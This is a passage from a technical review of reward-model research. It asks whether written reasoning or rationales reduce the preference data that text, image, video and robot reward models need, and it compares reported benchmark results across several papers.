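The largest claimed saving involves no training at all. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, used preference pairs to write a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model then follows when it judges answers. Their method, Auto-Rubric, works in three steps:

1. For each pair, a language model proposes criteria that would explain the label. A judge applies them, and if it picks the wrong answer, the model revises the criteria and tries again, up to ten times.
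2. A program converts the criteria into vectors and selects a set that points in as many different directions as possible, so near-duplicates drop out. It takes in ten pairs at a time and stops when new criteria add almost nothing.
3. The model sorts the remaining criteria, about 60 of them, under five headings.

The process stopped after 70 pairs. Xie and colleagues compare this with the 26 million pairs behind Skywork-Reward-V2, the scalar model trained on curated data, and report a 370,000-fold reduction. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

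| Model | Preference pairs | RewardBench 2 | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no rubric | 0 | 74.4 | 81.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, instructions from Arena-Hard | 0 | 78.9 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, Auto-Rubric | 70 | 80.9 | 84.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, built on Qwen3-8B | 26 million | 78.2 | 82.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, built on Llama 3.1 8B | 40 million | 86.5 | 90.9 |

Qwen3-8B came within 0.2 points of the scalar model's average without any pairs, so the same reasoning would give it an infinite saving. The 70 pairs account for the last 2.8 points, and human-written instructions from another benchmark supplied more than half of the gain on RewardBench 2. The Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 also beat every rubric judge in the comparison, including Claude 4 Sonnet, which averaged 88.9 with a rubric. Xie and colleagues call their method a "performance multiplier" that cannot make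 up for a weak language model.

Seventy pairs may still be enough to find the criteria people use, since those criteria are few and repeat from pair to pair. The language model still has to apply them, which is harder. Writing good criteria is also hard for a small model. *C2* (2026) trained 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges on 5,000 pairs and found that a judge could get worse when it used rubrics it had written itself. Training on both helpful and misleading rubrics fixed this, and Qwen3-8B then matched a judge that used rubrics from a model four times its size.

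Other teams use more preference pairs and train on the results. *OpenRubrics* (2025) keeps a generated rubric only if it leads to the same preference as the human label. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains the rubric writer and the judge together, using only preference labels.

### Step labels without people

In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained process reward models without human labels or reference answers. A 14-billion-parameter model wrote eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, then checked every solution 16 times, and the majority verdict on each step became its label. For each solution, they kept one check that agreed with the majority on every step.

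They used these data to train two kinds of model from the same 14-billion-parameter base. One gives a verdict on each step, and the other writes a reason before each verdict. The table gives F1 scores on ProcessBench:

| Source of the step labels | Verdicts only | Reasons and verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| One check per solution | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| Checks with the correct final answer supplied | 66.4 | 63.2 |
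| Majority of 16 checks | 67.5 | 65.7 |

The base model scored 52.2 before training. Sixteen checks without the answer gave better labels than checking with the answer, because a checker given the answer tends to approve faulty steps that lead to it and reject sound steps that don't. Rahman and colleagues also labelled 788 steps by hand. The majority verdict of the sixteen checks matched their labels on 89% of steps, and a single check matched them on 76%.

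The larger checker explains only part of the result. With a 14-billion-parameter checker, the verdict-only model still scored 65.1, higher than it did with single checks by the 32-billion-parameter checker. Repeated reasoning can evidently replace human labels in mathematics, at least when the errors differ from one check to the next.

The model that wrote reasons scored lower in every row. In this test, reasoning helped to produce the labels but not to apply them. However, the model with reasons was the better reward for training a policy, which averaged 47.4% accuracy on mathematics benchmarks, against 44.1% with the other model. Unlike ThinkPRM, both models started from a language model that had not been trained in long reasoning. Rahman and colleagues expect a reasoning model to do better.

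### Four costs

Claims that a reward model needs less data usually refer only to human labels. The model also depends on the prior training of its language model and any teacher model, the reasoning generated for its training data, and the computation it uses for each judgement.

| Method | Human labels | Existing models it relies on | Text generated for training | Each judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
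| ThinkPRM | About 8,000 steps | QwQ-32B and a 14B reasoning model | 1,000 checks, plus rejected ones | One long written check |
| Synthetic critiques | 5,000 pairs | GPT-4 Turbo or another critic | 10,000 critiques | A new critique, then a score |
| Rationales with DPO | 3,000 pairs | The 7B model being trained | 3,000 rationales | None, as there is no separate judge |
| Auto-Rubric | 70 pairs | The judge's own language model | Up to ten revisions per pair | Five votes using the rubric |
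| ScalePRM | None for training | Qwen3-32B | About a million checks | Step verdicts, with or without reasons |

Prior training is the easiest requirement to overlook. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which introduced the dataset of that name, reports that training a reasoning judge failed with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, and succeeded only with a model that had already learned to reason before answering. Jiao and colleagues found that reasoning judges beat scalar models only above about 14 billion parameters, and that one 7-billion-parameter reasoning judge did worse than even the weaker scalar models. Developers who can download a good reasoning model for free may not care about its earlier training, but that training matters a great deal when assessing the claim that reasoning itself replaces data.

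When a reward model has many solutions to judge, running it can become the largest expense. To train a policy, Rahman and colleagues generated 16 solutions to each of 17,000 problems, which requires 272,000 judgements in one pass through the data. ThinkPRM's checks are typically 1,000 to 5,000 tokens long, so grading all the solutions would take between 270 million and 1.4 billion tokens, compared with about one million in its own training set. A discriminative model only has to read the solutions. Reasoning therefore saves the most when labels are expensive and there are few judgements to make, such as when choosing among a handful of answers to a difficult question.

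### An experiment to isolate reasoning

To separate reasoning from everything that usually comes with it, a team could start from one language model and one set of preference pairs and train five reward models:

- a scalar model
- a verdict-only judge
- a reasoning judge that learns from its own judgements, using the labels to tell good ones from bad
- a reasoning judge that learns from a teacher's judgements
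- a scalar model that also learns from the teacher's verdicts on extra pairs, but never sees its reasoning

The team would train each model on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million pairs, and also test the untrained language model. The tests should include unfamiliar kinds of question and pairs in which the worse answer has the better style. The team could then compare how many pairs two models need to reach the same accuracy. If the scalar model takes 50,000 pairs to reach 80% and the self-taught judge takes 5,000, reasoning has reduced the labels needed by 90%. If only the judge with a teacher needs fewer labels, and the scalar model given the teacher's verdicts does equally well, the reduction came from the teacher's knowledge. A high score before any training would suggest that the ability came from the language model itself.

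*Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) came closest to testing this, but at a single data size. Mahan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 61,000 pairs from UltraFeedback as a scalar model, a verdict-only judge and a reasoning judge. The reasoning judge wrote its own judgements and learned by DPO to prefer those with correct verdicts. All three got about 73% to 74% of new UltraFeedback pairs right. On RewardBench, the reasoning judge scored 81.9%, the verdict-only judge 78.9% and the untrained model 77.8%. However, the reasoning judge took a majority vote over 32 samples. The paper reports that voting adds 3.8 points on RewardBench, which could account for the reasoning judge's entire 3-point lead over the verdict-only judge.

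The reasoning judge's lead was much larger after training on UltraInteract, a dataset of mathematics, code and logic. On new pairs of the same kind, it got 90.2% right and the scalar model about 94%. But on RewardBench's reasoning questions, the scalar model did worse than guessing, while the verdict-only judge scored 70.8% and the reasoning judge 87.2%. The untrained model scored 76.6%, so training without reasoning lowered accuracy on these questions and training with reasoning raised it. The gap is too large for a teacher or voting to explain.

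Mahan and colleagues also found that a judge can benefit less from imitating a much stronger model's reasoning than from imitating its own. After one round of imitation, a judge trained on GPT-4's reasoning scored 69.6% on RewardBench, while one trained on its own successful judgements scored 77.3%. The GPT-4 version reached 78.3% after two further rounds on its own judgements. Mahan and colleagues suspect that the small model could imitate GPT-4's reasoning on familiar questions but wrote something different on new ones.

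Other studies cover parts of the comparison across data sizes. Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues varied the number of pairs from 5,000 to 200,000, but their reward models needed an outside critic for every judgement. Just and colleagues used no teacher and varied the number from 1,000 to 12,000, but trained only policies. Khalifa and colleagues compared both kinds of process reward model at several sizes, but only the reasoning one learned from QwQ. None of these studies compares a self-taught reasoning judge with a scalar model from a thousand pairs to a million, or gives the scalar model the same teacher as the reasoning model. It is therefore unclear whether the advantage Mahan and colleagues found would persist at the scale of Skywork-Reward-V2, or fade as the benefit of critiques did by 200,000 pairs.

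## Do rationales help with images, video, speech and robots?

A reward model that judges text reasons in the same medium as the answers it checks. To judge a picture, a video or a robot's movements, the model first has to perceive what happened, and if it misses a misspelled sign, writing a rationale cannot make up for that. A rationale could still help by making the model check each part of the request instead of judging by the overall look.

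### Reconstructing the reasons behind image preferences

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RationalRewards*, trained an 8-billion-parameter judge of generated and edited images. It writes a justification and gives a score from 1 to 4 on up to four points: whether the image follows the request, whether an edit left the rest of the original alone, whether the result is physically plausible and free of visual flaws, and whether any lettering is correct. The team had 80,000 preference pairs (30,000 for editing and 50,000 for generation), but none came with reasons. They produced the reasons in three phases:

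1. A teacher, Qwen3-VL-32B, sees the request, both images and the human label, and writes a comparison that justifies the label.
2. The teacher reads the comparison again without the label and says which image is better. The team keeps the comparison only if this answer matches the label. About 72% pass.
3. The student, Qwen3-VL-8B, learns to write the remaining comparisons from the request and the images, without the label.

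The teacher also scored each image separately, with the comparison as a hint, so that the student could learn to rate single images.

Wang, Wei and colleagues derive the three phases from a standard inequality. Let x be the request and the images, y the human label and z a rationale. A student that writes before it decides gives the label the probability

P(y | x) = Σ_z P(z | x) P(y | x, z).

Nobody can compute this sum, because there are too many possible rationales. But take any distribution q over rationales, including one that depends on the label. Multiplying and dividing each term by q turns the sum into an average, and the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. It follows that

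ln P(y | x) ≥ E_q[ln P(y | x, z)] − KL(q(z | x, y) ‖ P(z | x)).

The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound. Phase 1 supplies q. The filter in phase 2 raises the first term by removing rationales that do not lead to the label. Phase 3 shrinks the second term, which is large when the student would rarely write those rationales without seeing the label.

Suppose people preferred image A. With probability 0.6, the student writes that the sign in B has a spelling mistake, and then picks A with probability 0.9. Otherwise it writes something vague and picks A with probability 0.5. Its overall chance of picking A is 0.74. If the filtered data contain only the spelling remark, the bound is ln 0.9 − ln(1/0.6) = −0.62. Training the student to make that remark with probability 0.9 raises the bound to −0.21 and the chance of picking A to 0.86.

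The bound doesn't require a rationale to be true. If people usually preferred the more colourful image, "A is more colourful" predicts the label well and belongs in the training data. The filter is also weaker than the derivation suggests. In the formula the teacher receives the images again, but the prompt in the paper's appendix contains only the request and the written comparison. If people preferred A, a comparison that invents a spelling mistake in B passes, because the filter catches an invented detail only when it favours the wrong image.

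### What the distillation test isolates

The table gives accuracy in per cent on tests of human preference. The distilled model started from the same 8-billion-parameter base and learned from the same amount of data by the same teacher, but the teacher did not have the human labels as an anchor:

| Model | Generation (Multimodal RewardBench 2) | Editing (Multimodal RewardBench 2) | Generation (GenAI-Bench) | Editing (GenAI-Bench) |
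|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, 8B | 59.4 | 61.7 | 55.1 | 50.1 |
| Plain distillation, 8B | 57.4 | 65.6 | 59.3 | 62.8 |
| Teacher, 32B | 64.1 | 67.3 | 66.9 | 76.3 |
| RationalRewards, 8B | 64.2 | 70.3 | 69.8 | 80.1 |

RationalRewards did better than its teacher on every test, though by only 0.1 points on the first, so it cannot be just a compressed copy. It beat plain distillation by 4.7 to 17.3 points. Wang, Wei and colleagues conclude that the gains come from their way of producing rationales and not simply from access to a larger model. The gap over plain distillation shows the value of the human labels, which reached the student through the hint and the filter. Because no model in the comparison learned from the labels alone, the gap does not show whether the reasons added anything.

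That would require a scalar model built on Qwen3-VL-8B and trained on the same 80,000 pairs. Neither the main experiments nor the appendix includes one.

The nearest substitute is the scalar model from *EditReward* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which was trained on more than 200,000 pairs labelled by trained annotators. Wang, Wei and colleagues took their 30,000 editing pairs from this dataset and also built a version of RationalRewards on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one of the two language models used in *EditReward*. On the *EditReward* benchmark, the version with reasons got 63.6% right and the scalar model 57.0%. This is encouraging, but Wang, Wei and colleagues list only 133 pairs for that benchmark, so the lead is about nine pairs.

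The larger lead on GenAI-Bench editing, 75.7% against 65.7%, is not reliable. The 65.7% comes from a version of the scalar model built on a different language model, and the two papers seem to score the benchmark differently, since Gemini 2.5 Flash gets 57.0% in one and 73.0% in the other.

The claim that RationalRewards needs 10 to 20 times less data also depends on which model it is compared with. It roughly holds against UnifiedReward, a general reward model for images and video trained on over a million pairs. Against the scalar editing model, the reduction in editing pairs is less than sevenfold. Wang, Wei and colleagues attribute part of the reduction to what the teacher model had already learned, one of the inputs that a count of human labels leaves out.

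A reward model may get some of the benefit of judging one point at a time without writing a rationale. Wu and colleagues had annotators score instruction following and visual quality separately, and gave their scalar model a separate output for each. This version scored 64.0% on GenAI-Bench, compared with 60.2% for a version whose outputs shared the same parameters. The two versions scored the same on the team's own benchmark.

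### Training image generators with written critiques

Wang, Wei and colleagues also used RationalRewards to train three image generators by reinforcement learning. They compared it with MultiReward, a scalar reward from earlier work, and with Qwen3-VL-32B, which can write critiques but had no preference training. The table shows overall scores on UniGenBench++, a test with ten categories such as layout, logic and lettering:

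| Generator | Before training | MultiReward | Qwen3-VL-32B | RationalRewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 61.0 | 60.1 | 66.5 (64.6) | 70.3 (67.9) |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 60.7 | 62.6 (59.6) | 66.7 (62.7) | 70.6 (65.8) |
| Qwen-Image | 78.4 | 75.6 | 80.2 (79.6) | 82.6 (81.1) |

The untrained generators' overall scores equal the average of their ten category scores, but several of the trained generators' scores do not. Where the overall score and the average differ by more than 0.1, the average is given in brackets. The two critique-writing rewards rank in the same order by either measure. By the averages, the scalar reward made all three generators worse. The paper's text also gives 62.55 and 66.71 as the comparison scores for FLUX.1-dev, but its tables list them under Stable Diffusion.

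MultiReward has a different base model and different training data, so its poor results are weak evidence about whether reasons help. The comparison with Qwen3-VL-32B is better evidence about the effect of preference training. By the recalculated averages, this untrained judge produced about half as much improvement as RationalRewards. Wang, Wei and colleagues attribute the rest mainly to RationalRewards' steadier scores, because an untrained judge can give quite different scores to two equally good images.

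The results for editing are similar. On ImgEdit-Bench, FLUX.1 Kontext scored 3.52 before training, 3.66 after training with the scalar editing model, 3.67 with Qwen3-VL-32B and 3.84 with RationalRewards.

A critique, unlike a single score, can also guide a second attempt. RationalRewards can critique a finished image and rewrite the request. If any of its scores is below 3, the generator runs once more with the new wording. The critique takes about 0.4 seconds per image and leaves the generator unchanged. On PICA-Bench, which tests whether edits respect physical effects such as reflections, this raised FLUX.1 Kontext's score from 41.1 to 48.1. Rewriting the request without first examining an image raised it to 45.3, and reinforcement learning with RationalRewards raised it to 44.3. The advantage over blind rewriting suggests that the critiques contain useful information about the particular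 image, although models not trained on preferences might be able to provide it too.

### Reasoning in the teacher only

Writing a critique for every image makes a reward model slow. In *Z-Reward*, Jin, Cai and colleagues (2026) tried to keep the benefit of reasoning without writing critiques. Their annotators scored images from 1 to 5, in half-point steps, for prompt alignment, realism, aesthetics and physical plausibility. A 27-billion-parameter teacher learned to reason about an image and then assign a probability to each possible score. If scores of 3.5, 4 and 4.5 have probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the reward is their weighted average, 4.05. A 9-billion-parameter student then learned to predict the teacher's probabilities directly from the image and the prompt, without seeing the teacher's reasoning. Its training minimised the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's distribution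 and its own.

Jin and colleagues trained several controls on the same two language models. The table shows how often each ranked two images for the same prompt as the annotators did, in per cent:

| Training | Writes reasons before scoring | 27B | 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 74.4 | 65.6 |
| Human scores only | No | 81.4 | 74.6 |
| RewardDance, an earlier method | No | 84.3 | 78.2 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | Yes | 86.0 | 77.0 |
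| GRPO with direct training on scores and score gaps | Yes | 89.6 | 84.0 |
| Distillation from the 27B teacher | No | – | 88.6 |

The 9-billion-parameter student came within a point of its teacher and beat the model of its own size that wrote reasons. It outputs one token per score, while the reasoning models average about 750. Jin and colleagues also tried to teach the small model to reason like the teacher, but it scored only 83.1%. They argue that a reward model needs to reproduce the teacher's judgement, not the steps that led to it.

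This is close to the model in the previous section's proposed experiment that learns from a teacher's verdicts but not from its reasoning. It is evidence against the idea that a judge has to write out its reasoning when it judges, though the teacher may still have needed to. Jin and colleagues did not distil a student from a teacher trained without reasoning, so the gain could come from the teacher's size or from its graded probabilities, which carry more information than a single human score.

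The controls also leave it unclear whether reasoning helps the teacher. Reinforcement learning with reasons beat training on human scores by 4.7 points in the larger model and 2.4 in the smaller one, but the training algorithm changed as well. At the smaller size, RewardDance did slightly better than GRPO without writing out any reasoning when it scored images, although its training used reasoning that another model had written after the fact. Adding direct training on scores and on the gaps between them brought another 3.5 and 6.9 points, but no model without reasoning was trained with the same combination. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that this direct training may occasionally make the score depend less on the written reasoning.

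All these results come from an internal test set that uses the same scoring guide as the training data, so they do not show whether the student would stay accurate on unfamiliar kinds of image, where a shortcut would do the most harm. The models' accuracy differed mostly on pairs with similar human scores. When the human scores differed by more than half a point, the untrained 27-billion-parameter model already ranked 95.4% of pairs correctly, and the best version ranked 98.9% correctly.

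### Video judges with and without reasons

*Think, then Score* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest controlled comparison for video. Its reward model, DeScore, writes an analysis of a video, and then a small scoring layer computes a single number from the network's internal state. The team trained DeScore on 22,000 pairs of generated videos, which people had compared on objects, movement, surroundings, style and camera work.

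In the first stage of training, the analyses came from Qwen3-VL-8B, the same model that DeScore starts from, so no stronger teacher was involved. The team kept only analyses that agreed with the human labels. For some examples, they also hid the analysis at random so that the scoring layer could not rely on it alone. The table gives accuracy in per cent, leaving out ties on the two benchmarks from other sources:

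| Version | Same kind of video | GenAI-Bench | VideoGen-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, first stage | 58.8 | 58.5 | 58.9 |
| Reasoning, first stage | 61.5 | 63.6 | 65.4 |
| Reasoning, sometimes hidden in training | 65.6 | 68.5 | 67.2 |
| Full DeScore | 73.4 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| VideoAlign, an earlier scalar model | 64.2 | 72.8 | 72.2 |

Reasoning added 2.7 points on familiar videos and 5.1 and 6.5 points on the two outside benchmarks. We would expect a larger gain on unfamiliar data if reasoning weakened shortcuts. But the version without reasoning was a weak baseline, not far above guessing even on familiar videos. VideoAlign, which also doesn't use reasoning, did much better than any first-stage version on the outside benchmarks.

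On familiar videos, sometimes hiding the analysis during training improved performance more than adding the analysis had. Without this step, the scoring layer apparently relied too much on the model's written analysis and too little on the video. Wang, Li and colleagues support this explanation with their finding that the model's attention covered both the video and the text after training with some analyses hidden.

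The full DeScore beat VideoAlign on all three tests, and the team reports using 76% less training data than leading reward models. But the second stage used analyses and detailed scores from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and rewarded DeScore for matching the scores on individual points. The team did not give the same information to a scalar model.

They also tested UnifiedReward-Think, the model from *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025). It learns to reason about images and video in three stages: a cold start, rejection sampling (generating several judgements and training on the successful ones) and GRPO. It scored 58.2% on VideoGen-Bench, compared with 56.4% for UnifiedReward, which gives scores without reasoning. On GenAI-Bench the figures were 70.9% and 68.6%, and on DeScore's own test set 57.8% and 49.2%. The improvement is consistent, but it may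 not come from reasoning alone, because UnifiedReward-Think also had extra training. VideoAlign scored higher than UnifiedReward-Think on all three tests.

Reasons did not help in every way that He, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VideoScore2*, measured. They collected 27,168 generated videos, and annotators scored each from 1 to 5 for visual quality, match with the prompt and physical consistency. The team then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on these scores with and without written rationales:

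| Test | Without rationales | With rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring, their own benchmark | 32.2 | 39.8 |
| Scoring, MJ-Bench-Video | 59.1 | 66.9 |
| Scoring, VideoPhy2 | 21.8 | 30.0 |
| Choosing the better video, VideoGen-RewardBench | 54.7 | 50.8 |
| Choosing the better video, T2VQA-DB | 58.6 | 52.4 |

Rationales raised accuracy by about eight points when the model scored individual videos, including on two outside benchmarks, but lowered it by four to six points when the model chose between two videos. The second task is closer to what a reward model does in training, so the drop matters more here.

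Part of the explanation may be how He and colleagues turned the model's output into a reward. They multiplied its most likely whole-number score by the probability of that score, so a 3 with probability 0.9 (2.7) beats a 4 with probability 0.6 (2.4). They also counted two videos as tied if the resulting scores differed by up to 5% of the scale. After writing several hundred words, a model may put nearly all its probability on one score, and two slightly different videos then get almost the same reward. He and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits another of their findings. When the finished model gave plain whole numbers, its accuracy on T2VQA-DB fell from 50.6% to 30.2%.

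The rationales were also partly machine-written. Annotators wrote short comments, and Claude 4 Sonnet expanded them into full analyses with its own scores. In a sample of 14,853 scores, Claude's matched the annotators' 32% of the time and differed by one point 52% of the time. When the difference was at most one point, He and colleagues kept the human score, and when it was two, they averaged the scores. GPT-5-mini then edited the analysis to fit the final score, for example by changing "slight blur" to "noticeable blur". The judge therefore learned partly from descriptions edited to match a score, which could teach it to justify scores as well as to find faults.

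*GRADEO* (2025) provides a smaller piece of evidence for rationales. It trained a video judge to write a description and an overview before giving a score. Training on the score alone did not improve the model's agreement with people.

### Speech

None of these studies covers speech, so their results may not carry over to it. A reward model could judge the words of a spoken answer and ignore how they are delivered. Li and colleagues trained models to grade answers about pictures, and these similarly relied on the text and largely ignored the picture. Written reasoning could make a model more likely to ignore delivery, because a wrong date is easier to describe in writing than an odd intonation.

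A useful test would be to train the same audio model on the same preference pairs, once with written reasons and once without. The test would include pairs in which two voices speak identical words, because a judge that relies only on the transcript could do no better than chance on them.

### Using a stated reason to score a robot's movements

In robotics, a reward model usually compares trajectories, which are records of what the robot observed and did. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that has to pick up a box large enough for some toys. If the large box is always red and the small one always blue in the training pairs, a preference for the large red box could be based on size or colour. Adding a reason such as "because the box is larger" shows that size mattered.

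Their method, ReCouPLe, turns the reason into a direction. A language model that stays fixed during training converts the reason into a vector ψ and the description of the task into a vector θ. A trainable network converts the trajectory into a vector φ, and the reward is the inner product φ · θ. ReCouPLe splits φ into a part along the reason and a part at right angles to it:

φ_along = (φ · ψ / |ψ|²) ψ, and φ_rest = φ − φ_along.

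The reward then splits into φ_along · θ and φ_rest · θ. Training applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the first part only, so the stated reason has to account for the preference. The strict version of ReCouPLe also penalises the squared difference between the two trajectories' second parts. A looser version only encourages the trajectories to differ more in the first part than in the second. Another penalty stops the first part from making up the entire reward.

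Suppose the part along the reason adds 2 to the score for a large box and 1 for a small one, while the rest adds 3 for red and 0 for blue. The large red box scores 5 and the small blue one scores 1, so the training pair is ranked correctly. If the colours are swapped, the small red box scores 4 and the large blue one only 2, so the ranking is wrong. The strict penalty on the training pair is (3 − 0)² = 9. Reducing it to zero removes the effect of colour, so the large box scores higher in either colour.

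The network could encode colour in the direction meant for size, because colour and size predict the preference equally well within one task. Using the same reason in several tasks with different colours makes that mistake harder. Hwang and colleagues built simulated tasks in which an arm has to pick up, place, push or pull the larger of two cubes. The larger cube was always red for picking and pulling, and always blue for placing and pushing. The reason given for every preference was that the cube is larger. They then tested the reward models with the colours swapped.

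The table gives average accuracy after the swap, in per cent. One control learned from labels alone. Another received the same reasons and learned to predict which trajectory fitted them better, without splitting the reward:

| Input | Tasks in training | Labels only | Reasons as an extra task | Strict ReCouPLe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured position, size and colour | 2 | 71.0 | 71.0 | 88.0 |
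| Measured position, size and colour | 4 | 86.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| Camera images | 2 | 42.0 | 55.2 | 84.7 |
| Camera images | 4 | 70.5 | 88.9 | 98.5 |

With two tasks, ReCouPLe was far more accurate than either control. The control that used the reasons as an extra task improved much less or not at all, so having the reasons was not enough by itself. With four tasks and measured inputs, the model trained on labels alone was almost as accurate as ReCouPLe, so comparisons from more varied tasks helped nearly as much as reasons. With camera images, where colour is presumably easier to pick up than size, ReCouPLe still led the labels-only model by 28 points.

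Hwang and colleagues report gains of up to 1.5 times in reward accuracy under such shifts. The 1.5 figure matches the picking task with measured inputs, where strict ReCouPLe got 82.0% right and an ordinary model trained on that task alone got 54.0%. Compared with an ordinary model trained on two tasks, which got 60.0%, the ratio is about 1.4.

They also tested whether reasons help with a task outside the training data. They trained reward models on pushing a puck, pushing it past a wall, and lifting it over a wall to a target. The new task was to lift the puck to a target with no wall. Here each preference could have a different reason, such as "lifts puck cleanly". A program chose the reason at random from the parts of the simulator's true reward, with a higher probability for parts on which the winning trajectory had a larger lead. On the new task, the model trained on labels alone was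 right in 54.7% of pairs, the strict version of ReCouPLe in 66.3% and the looser one in 62.7%. Policies trained on ReCouPLe's rewards performed up to twice as well on new tasks as those trained with the controls.

Simulated reasons are unusually reliable. They are always correct in the cube tasks, and in the puck tasks they come from the same formula that produced the labels. A person might give a vague reason or leave out the one that mattered. Hwang and colleagues varied the wording, and using 16 paraphrases raised accuracy on the picking task from 82.0% to 86.7%. They did not test false reasons or try the method on real robots.

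ReCouPLe also generates no text, unlike the judges of images and video. It uses reasons only to train the reward model, which afterwards needs just the trajectory and the task description. Its results support using reasons as supervision, but they are not evidence for reasoning before a verdict.

Hwang and colleagues also directly compared adding reasons with adding data, by varying the number of preference pairs per task in the two-task setting with measured inputs. On picking with swapped colours, the ordinary model, trained on labels alone, reached 57.3% with 200 pairs and 69.3% with 2,000. Strict ReCouPLe reached 73.3% with 200 pairs, more than the ordinary model achieved with ten times as many, and 91.3% with 2,000. The reduction in data was smaller on placing, where ReCouPLe reached 74.7% with 200 pairs and the ordinary model needed 500 to pass that figure.

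ReCouPLe worked nearly as well when only a quarter of the pairs had reasons. With 1,000 pairs per task, it got 78.3% right on picking and 94.0% on placing, compared with 82.0% and 94.0% when every pair had a reason.

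## Do reasoning judges hold up on new domains and against known biases?

Hwang and colleagues knew which shortcut their robot's reward model might learn, and tested for it by swapping the colours. A judge of text has to handle subjects it never saw in training, and avoid preferring a worse answer because of its length, position or supposed author. Reasoning might help with both, or it might only replace one set of shortcuts with another. Researchers have mostly tested this on fixed sets of answers, which no policy has optimised to score highly with the judge.

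### Four kinds of reward model in fourteen subjects

Much of the evidence for process reward models comes from mathematics. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) built scalar and reasoning versions of both outcome and process reward models on the same language models, then compared all four types across many subjects. The scalar process model scored each solution by its lowest-scoring step. The reasoning process model rejected a solution at the first step it labelled wrong.

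Each model picked the best of several solutions to a question. In mathematics, with PRM800K's human step labels, the results agreed with earlier work. The scalar process model beat the scalar outcome model, and both reasoning models beat the scalar ones. The outcome reasoning model did slightly better than the process reasoning model.

The wider test used MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option exam questions in 14 subjects. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model generated the training solutions, and a 70-billion-parameter one labelled their steps. QwQ-32B generated checks for the reasoning models to imitate, and Lee and colleagues discarded any checks that did not match the labels.

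The ranking changed here. The reasoning outcome model was best overall and did not fall notably behind in any subject. The two scalar models were about equal, and the reasoning process model came last. The pattern was the same with two smaller base models.

Lee and colleagues also tested the models, without further training, on graduate-level science, medicine and law. The reasoning outcome model was again the best in science. In medicine and law, both reasoning models clearly beat the scalar ones on solutions by SmolLM3-3B, a small open model. This is good evidence that a reasoning judge can handle unfamiliar subjects, although the scalar models did not have the benefit of QwQ's checks.

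Lee and colleagues also trained a separate reward model on each subject. The scalar models did much worse than those trained on all 14 subjects, while the reasoning models did only slightly worse and sometimes better. Scalar models evidently depended more on data from other subjects, which fits the claim that reasoning reduces the need for labels.

### Why checking every step can accumulate error

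A process model accepts a solution only if it accepts every step. If it accepts each sound step 98% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will accept 90% of sound solutions with 5 steps, 67% with 20 steps and 36% with 50.

Lee and colleagues prove a more general version. For both process models, the expected squared error in the logarithm of the reward grows at least linearly with the number of steps, provided that steps add some error on average and errors in nearby steps are not too closely correlated. For outcome models, they derive a bound that does not depend on length, but they have to assume that the variance of the model's error is limited. A judge could also lose track of a long solution, so the measurements matter more than the proof.

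Process models did lose considerably more accuracy than outcome models as solutions got longer. The table shows how each model's gain over majority voting correlated with the average number of steps in a subject, and how long the model took per solution:

| Reward model | Correlation of gain with length | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar outcome | 0.316 | 0.0005 |
| Scalar process | −0.058 | 0.0005 |
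| Reasoning outcome | 0.399 | 0.0571 |
| Reasoning process | −0.608 | 0.0306 |

A correlation of −0.058 across only 14 subjects does not indicate a trend, so this comparison supports the explanation for the reasoning process model but not for the scalar one.

Long solutions also give the writer more chances to make a mistake and correct it. In ProcessBench, 15.3% of solutions contain a wrong step but reach the right answer. Process models did especially badly on these because their training treats everything after the first error as wrong. However, the label does not distinguish solutions where the error is corrected from those that are right by luck. Rejecting both is a fault if the user only wants the right answer, but a developer who wants to reward sound working might prefer it.

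When Lee and colleagues replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions, the outcome models became much less accurate, so they were not simply recognising correct answers.

Filtering caused another problem for the reasoning process model. A check by QwQ was kept only if it agreed with the label on every step, and checks of long solutions rarely did. This left about 94,000 checks, compared with 172,000 for the outcome version. To match the test solutions in length, the solutions in these checks would have had to change by 3.1 steps on average, compared with 0.5 for the outcome version. The model gained least in the subjects where this mismatch was largest. But better labels and a looser filter hardly reduced the mismatch and did not improve the results, so it is unclear how much of the failure the filter explains. ThinkPRM, which did well outside mathematics, also checks single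 steps, but it learned from human step labels.

### Judging stories

A judge cannot work out the right answer to a writing prompt. For *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of stories that Reddit users had written for the same prompt, and counted the one with clearly more upvotes as preferred. The preferred story also had to be the later post, so that it had less time to collect votes. They then removed pairs until longer and shorter stories were preferred equally often. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 newer ones for testing.

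The best scalar model and the best verdict-only judge each agreed with the votes in 78% of test pairs. A judge trained to reproduce GPT-4.1's reasoning before its verdict agreed in 72%, just below the best untrained judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 73%. Larger reasoning judges did better, but none exceeded 74%.

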